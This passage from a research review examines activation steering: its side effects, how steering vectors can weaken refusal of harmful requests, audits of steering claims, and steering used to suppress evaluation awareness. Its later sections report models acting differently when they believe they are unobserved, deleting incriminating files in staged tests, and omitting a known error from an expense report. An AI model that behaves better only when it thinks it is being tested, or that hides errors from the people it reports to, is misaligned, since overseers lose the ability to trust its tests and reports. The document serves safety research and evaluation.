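The average difference reduces relevance almost as much as it strengthens the concept. The trained vectors, which Heyman and Vandeputte had found to beat prompting on an earlier benchmark, express the concept more strongly than prompting does but reduce relevance over four times as much. Yang and colleagues also combined eleven equally weighted measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and truthfulness. No steering method in either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects.

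The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, as on that earlier benchmark, so the gap may be smaller for broad traits. The results in other languages raise a more general concern. With most methods, the concept appeared in responses about as strongly as in English, but the responses were less relevant to the request. Someone who checks a vector only in English may therefore underestimate its side effects.

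Weak steering sometimes improved other scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, the gains disappeared or became losses, as expected of a first-order effect. Other losses occur whichever direction one steers. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with contrastive activation addition and tested it on school mathematics, where it scored 81.9% without steering. The score fell by 6.8 points when they added a corrigibility vector and by 3.8 when they subtracted it.

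If the change is aα + bα² at strength α, then

a + b = −6.8 and −a + b = −3.8

which gives a = −1.5 and b = −5.3. Most of the loss comes from the second-order term, which has the same sign in both directions. One plausible explanation is that training has already brought the model close to its best at mathematics, so a push either way makes it worse. The cost depends on the model. Adding any of the three vectors that Li and Kasneci tested lowered the mathematics score by at most 1.7 points in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B.

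Chen, Arditi and colleagues suggest a way to avoid some of these side effects in *Persona Vectors* (2025), for cases where an unwanted trait comes from fine-tuning. In their experiments, fine-tuning on flawed data could make models more malicious, more sycophantic or more prone to making things up. Subtracting the trait's vector afterwards reduced the trait but could also lower accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They therefore added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait during training, the weights had to change less towards the trait to fit the data. This limited the trait's growth and preserved more of the model's general ability. The method only helps people who control the training, and it prevents an unwanted trait from developing rather than adding a wanted one to a finished model.

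### Refusing harmful requests

Adding a vector built for a harmless purpose can weaken or strengthen a model's refusal of harmful requests. Researchers disagree about whether the vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts this effect. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that in five of six models, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in how much the vector changed the model's compliance with harmful requests. Vectors pointing along the refusal direction strengthened refusal, and those pointing against it weakened refusal. In the sixth and smallest model, with three billion parameters, the cosine explained only 2%.

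Ong and colleagues found no such link. Across their three models, the correlation between this cosine and the change in refusal was between −0.22 and −0.11. The correlation would need to be clearly positive for the cosine to be a useful warning sign, and the confidence intervals extend no higher than 0.19.

Both groups tested Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain their different results. Li and colleagues used few vectors, about nine per model judging by the reported p-values, and measured refusal under attempts to bypass it. Ong and colleagues used 46 to 51 vectors per model and measured refusal on ordinary and borderline requests, where there is often little reason to refuse. Overlap may matter mainly when someone is trying to bypass refusal. Testing this would require measuring refusal in both settings with the same vectors.

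Li and colleagues' follow-up casts doubt on overlap as the main cause. When they removed the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding it, the changes in compliance shrank by only 11 to 25% on average. This can happen if the refusal direction isn't the gradient of refusal. For example, with a gradient of (1, 1), a refusal direction of (1, 0) and a steering vector of (1, 3), the effect on refusal is 4 per unit of strength. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 3), which still has an effect of 3. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, and that later layers may restore what they removed. A large overlap is a good reason to test a vector's effect on refusal, but vectors with a small overlap need testing too.

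Li and Kasneci reduce the loss of refusals by learning a direction u to remove from the steering vector. They subtract the vector's component along u and rescale the result to the original length. They train u to make the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered model does. Training must also keep the model's answers to prompts about the steered trait close to those under the original vector, without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

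The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over seven test conditions and three steered traits: corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

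The corrected vectors strengthened refusal in both Qwen models, which complied less often than they had without steering. In written answers, the vectors' average effect on the steered trait was 105% of the original in Qwen2.5 7B, 88% in Qwen2.5 14B and 113% in Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than without steering.

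How much of the trait remains depends on how strictly one enforces the first limit. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5 14B, the original vector raised the trait score by 1.64 points on a ten-point scale. The corrected vector raised it by 1.52 points under the strictest setting and only 0.65 under the loosest, but the loosest setting gave slightly better protection.

Each vector also needs its own correction. The learned directions for the three traits had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84, so they overlap only partly. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of these directions from a sycophancy vector for Qwen2.5 7B, the vector's effect on compliance fell from an increase of 10.6 percentage points to an increase of 4.7. Removing a direction learned specifically for the sycophancy vector brought compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Learning one direction takes 90 to 120 minutes on a single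 high-end graphics processor.

The correction protects only what is measured during its training. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the corrigibility vector lowered the mathematics score by 6.8 points before the correction and 6.7 points after it.

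## What can safety work rest on a steering result?

Safety researchers use steering to correct models that people already use, for example by making them flatter users less. They also use it to test what a model would do if it believed something else, such as that nobody was testing it, and to show that an internal concept causes a behaviour, for example that a model refuses a request because it recognises harm. An error that hardly matters for one of these purposes can ruin a result for another.

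| Purpose | Errors it can tolerate | Errors that ruin it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a deployed model | The vector represents something other than its label | Wrong-way effects on some prompts, harmful side effects |
| Testing a model under another belief | No effect on many prompts, clumsy text | The vector changes the tested behaviour directly, or leaves the belief in place |
| Showing that a concept is a cause | Small or uneven effects | Unrelated vectors work as well, or the vector contains a second concept |

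Someone using a steering vector to correct a deployed model doesn't need to know why the vector works. A vector labelled "honesty" may correct the behaviour even if it really represents caution. But it affects every answer, including those that were fine without it, and a typical vector also shifts more than twenty other behaviours.

A test that uses a steering vector to change a model's belief can be useful even if it fails on most prompts, because even a few harmful actions are worth knowing about. But if the vector itself makes harmful actions more likely, the result isn't evidence about the belief's effect. Finding no harmful actions is also inconclusive, because the vector may not have changed the belief.

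### Giving every vector the same dose

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) sets out how to audit claims that a vector works because of the concept it is named after. Its main case is a contrastive activation addition vector against sycophancy, added at layer 28 of Qwen3 14B. The vector raised the logit difference by an average of 4.23 over 128 two-answer questions, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 69.

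The usual control for such an effect is a random vector of the same length. But a model's predictions are far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two vectors of equal length can disturb them by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength c of every vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a KL divergence of about 0.1. For small changes,

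KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for one vector and 1 for another, the second vector gets twice the strength. The change in a behaviour score s is then

Δs ≈ √(2 KL) × v·∇s / √(vᵀFv)

At a fixed KL divergence, a vector scores well if it changes the behaviour a lot compared with how much it changes predictions in general. The researchers set the strengths without using the behaviour scores, so they couldn't pick strengths that favoured a particular vector.

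The sycophancy vector was compared with 320 control vectors of each of three kinds. The last column shows how many controls had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the tested vector.

| Control vectors | 95% had an effect below | Beat 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 8% |
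| Same example pairs, signs shuffled | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the vector passed against the first two kinds of control and failed against the shuffled controls. The failure was narrow, since the vector would have passed if only two of the 320 shuffled controls had beaten it.

The audit also requires the effect to hold for the questions that respond worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so at least seven questions moved clearly the wrong way. By this measure, the vector failed against all three kinds of control. Luo and colleagues don't know how easily a good vector could pass this stricter test, so they conclude that specificity is unproven but not ruled out.

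### Why shuffled controls resemble the vector they test

A shuffled control is the average of the differences from the original example pairs, after each difference has been reversed with a probability of one half. This average can still contain the concept. Suppose that there are 100 differences of length 1, each with a component of 0.6 along the tested vector and a remainder of 0.8 in a direction unique to that difference.

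After the random reversals, most of the 0.6 components cancel, but chance typically leaves a surplus of about √100 = 10 on one side, which adds up to 6. If the remainders are perpendicular to one another, their sum has length 0.8 × √100 = 8. The total has length 10, and its cosine with the tested vector is 0.6, or −0.6 if the surplus is on the other side. With 10,000 pairs, the two parts are 60 and 80, so the cosine is the same. Averaging makes the shuffled vector very short, but matching the KL divergence scales it up again.

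In general, the typical size of the cosine is approximately

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

where u is the tested vector rescaled to length 1. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61 and the measured cosines had a standard deviation of 0.58. Across 21 combinations of example set, model and layer, all from the Qwen family, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

All four controls that beat the sycophancy vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so their better performance is weak evidence against the concept. The significance test may still be valid if the two examples in each pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, but it can't distinguish the vector from alternatives that share much of its direction. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the controls' cosines alongside the p-value, which requires no further runs of the model.

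Random directions have the opposite weakness, because they are nearly perpendicular to the tested vector and so are easy to beat. When the researchers grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the vector, the average effect rose steeply at first and then levelled off:

| Cosine with the tested vector | Average effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 |
| −0.49 | −0.70 |
| 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 0.30 | 3.07 |
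| 0.49 | 3.60 |
| 0.90 | 4.13 |
| 1.00 (the vector itself) | 4.23 |

A vector with a cosine of only 0.30 had 73% of the full effect. Many different vectors would therefore pass as "the" sycophancy vector in an ordinary steering test, much as Venkatesh and Kurapath's algebra predicts. The groups mix three kinds of control, so cosine may not explain all the differences between them.

The effect depends on direction. Subtracting the vector changed the score by −3.90, so nearly all of the effect reverses with the vector. Random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average. Since a random direction is as likely as its opposite, first-order effects should average out, so this rise probably comes from disturbing the model. Without the random-direction control, one might have attributed the rise to the concept.

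### Which vectors passed

An audit that no vector can pass would be useless, so Luo and colleagues also tested two vectors they expected to work better. One makes a model continue English text in French, and the other reduces toxic language. They compared each vector with 999 controls of each kind on 512 test items.

| Vector | Model | Average effect | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Qwen3 14B | 12.5 | Passed |
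| French | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.23 | Passed |
| Less toxic | Qwen3 14B | 1.12 | Failed |
| Less toxic | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2.65 | Passed |

The French vector in DeepSeek passed with an effect less than a third the size of the sycophancy effect that failed, so the size of an effect is a poor guide to whether it is specific. The comparison between the two audits isn't quite fair, because the shuffled controls for the French and toxicity vectors were probably easier to beat. The researchers made those controls by reversing exactly eight of every 16 differences. If all the differences have the same component along the tested vector, this cancels it completely. None of the three passes held up when Luo and colleagues allowed a small departure from the assumption that the examples in a pair are interchangeable.

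### Less flattery or more contradiction

Even a vector that beats every control could be mislabelled. For example, a model that always contradicts the user would look less sycophantic on questions where the user is mistaken. To check for this, Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. They tested Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways.

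In all four combinations of model and score, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, so the vector had made the model more inclined to disagree. Only the fourth, Qwen with one of the two scores, looked like a gain in accuracy.

In written answers, human raters found that the vector made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to mistaken users, and no less often to users who were right. In Qwen, the gain was under two points. Qwen had done better than DeepSeek on scored choices but did worse in writing, so testing one format cannot replace testing the other.

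This two-sided test takes little work and matters for all three purposes. A company that wants less flattery doesn't want a model that disputes correct statements, and a researcher can't use a vector that represents opposition as evidence that the model represents truthfulness.

### Steering a model to believe that nobody is testing it

Safety testers assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. Developers often measure it by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) recounts a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards,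 compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, although its rate of spontaneous mentions was lower, at 2.3% compared with 11.0%.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to remove evaluation awareness by steering. The researchers chose 14 vectors and subtracted one at a time at every token. Ten were directions from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

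They tested the model on staged situations that offer it a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct:

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave | over 80% | 0 | at most 8–9%, mostly 0–5% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent |
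| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the 100 scenarios, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, and some led to misaligned actions. As a control, the researchers used ten random directions from the sparse autoencoder, which reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions in roughly 1,000 responses. Chance or general disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain eight or nine misaligned actions, though a single one among 50 or 100 responses is weak evidence.

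The control was weaker for the four vectors made from prompt pairs, because the researchers had matched the control's length only to the autoencoder directions. They also couldn't rule out that some vectors combine awareness of tests with good behaviour. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention right or wrong. The separation between test awareness and good behaviour is less obvious for one of the ten directions, labelled "rationalism and AI safety".

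In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With a vector for awareness of being tested subtracted, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness had influenced the refusal. But the steered model also skipped the reasoning that usually precedes such an action, so subtracting the vector may simply have made it think less carefully.

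Evidence from unsteered answers partly addresses this. In an earlier version of the model, Anthropic found that activity along four of the autoencoder directions predicted whether the model would misbehave, even among answers that didn't mention a test. The prediction was better than chance but weak, which is consistent with the directions having a small causal role.

The highest rate, 8–9%, came from the most effective of 14 vectors on scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, so it is not an estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. The result supports the more modest conclusion that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero without steering partly because it recognised the test.

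### Better controls in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic ran a similar test on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using three vectors built from many automatically generated prompt pairs. The pairs contrasted agents that do and don't recognise a test, monitored and unmonitored outputs, and agents that do and don't behave differently when watched.

The control vectors also came from contrasting sentences, but on neutral topics, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. This avoids both weaknesses that Luo and colleagues found. The controls are built the same way as the tested vectors, unlike random directions, and they don't reuse the same examples, unlike shuffled controls. But Anthropic still set the strengths by vector length, so some controls may have disturbed the model's predictions less than the vectors they were compared with.

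Subtracting the awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest effect was on cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still behaved better than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

When Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three vectors, the effect on deception and on leaving out important information was slightly larger than in earlier models, though still modest overall. Anthropic also included the test in its May 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. Repeating the test with the same vectors helps to show changes between models only if the vectors suppress awareness equally well in each.

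### Subtracting a belief or stating its opposite

To check how well a vector suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, researchers need to know when the model recognises a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in tests, so that their behaviour shows what they recognise. One such model, which Donnelly and colleagues cite, wrote type hints (optional notes in Python code) only during tests. Steering it towards ordinary use made it write fewer of them.

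Donnelly and colleagues wanted a sign that would work outside programming. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents about X100, a fictional family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The system prompt then told the model that it was an X100.

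They tried to change the model's belief in two ways, by adding a sentence to the prompt and by adding a vector at six layers. The vector's direction contrasts tests with ordinary use. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the symbol.

| Questions | No change | Prompt: "test" | Vector: test | Prompt: "not a test" | Prompt: "deployed" | Vector: deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
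| MMLU (knowledge) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that vectors work less well than prompts. This is clear when the goal is to make the model believe it is being tested, and when the prompt flatly denies that it is. But the vector reduced the symbol more than the "deployed" prompt did on all 14 sets of questions where they steered the model. They point out that a deployed model can still be tested, so the "deployed" prompt leaves room for doubt.

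The prompts may also have an unfair advantage. The model had learned a rule that links tests to the symbol, so a sentence saying that this is a test could trigger the rule without changing what the model infers from the question. In a real safety test, a suspicious model might discount a visible statement that nobody is testing it.

The vector worked least well in the case that matters most for safety tests, where the model detected that almost every question was a test. On MMLU, for example, the symbol still appeared in 90.6% of answers after steering. A steered model that behaves well on such questions may do so because it still detects the test. Developers should therefore measure how much test awareness remains before treating good behaviour as reassuring.

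The symbol is a limited measure because it tracks the exam-like features that the original model tends to mention, but not the model's suspicions about a user's intentions. It was also rare in tasks where the model uses tools, even when the prompt announced a test. Donnelly and colleagues measured recognition, but they did not measure whether the model became less safe when recognition fell.

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) took 200 prompts that models had confidently classified as tests and tried to make the models classify them as ordinary use. Across six smaller models, with up to about 14 billion parameters, steering changed 27.0% of the classifications, rewriting the prompt changed 48.2%, and doing both changed 70.5%. Steering alone worked better in the larger models. These classifications show what a model recognises,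 but they don't show what it would do.

Another approach, which avoids steering, is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the UK AI Security Institute did this. The model mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of unprompted trials. But when asked to compare real deployment data with a synthetic copy, it identified the real data 95% of the time. The institute concludes that it can't be confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in use.

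### Models that detect the vector

A model that notices a steering vector has a new reason to think it is being tested. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect an added vector and name the concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. Before training, no model detected more than about 8%.

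The trained models recognised vectors made by other methods only if these pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, so they had not learned to detect interference in general.

Training models to detect steering vectors made all five models tested on factual questions easier to steer to a wrong answer, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, whereas the trained ones kept writing fluently and gave the wrong answer. The mechanism a trained model uses to report the vector apparently does not cancel it. Untrained models, by contrast, occasionally recover by restarting after their text has gone off topic.

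Models rarely detect steering vectors without special training, so detection is a limited problem for tests of evaluation awareness for now. But testers can no longer assume that a model won't notice steering. They can check whether it has by asking the steered model if anything seems unusual and by looking for such remarks in its reasoning.

### Monitoring a deployed model and steering it

Developers can also read activations without changing them. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates the activation at each token into a short description, and had another model look for descriptions that conflicted with what Opus 5 wrote. In one case, Opus 5 was auditing expenses, noticed that two rules counted the same receipt twice, and wrote that it would mention the overlap. The descriptions at that point referred to a grader who probably wouldn't care, although the task didn't mention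 grading. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

Monitoring needs less evidence than steering does. A description of a network's internal state can help people decide where to look even if that state didn't cause the behaviour. A false alarm wastes someone's time, whereas a bad steering vector changes the answer a user receives.

According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic already runs monitors built on such translation tools in production, but his team doesn't yet trust them as a main line of defence. Results from Donnelly and colleagues support this caution. They tested three kinds of tool for reading activations, and none could reliably predict when their model would print the symbol. Just before the model began to reason, the direction that steered it best was no better than chance as a detector.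 A vector that works for steering may therefore be useless for monitoring, and vice versa.

Using steering to correct a deployed model requires the most evidence about its effects in ordinary use. The system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview describe using steering to test models, where a steering strength that slightly damages the text is acceptable. The same vectors would need much more testing before anyone added them to a product.

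Adding the evaluation-awareness vector, instead of subtracting it, might make a deployed model behave better, but it could also do harm. A model that took every situation for a test might refuse to deal with a real emergency. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine that was poisoning the water of nearby villages. Without steering, it recognised a test and refused to continue the role-play, which was harmless because the mine wasn't real.
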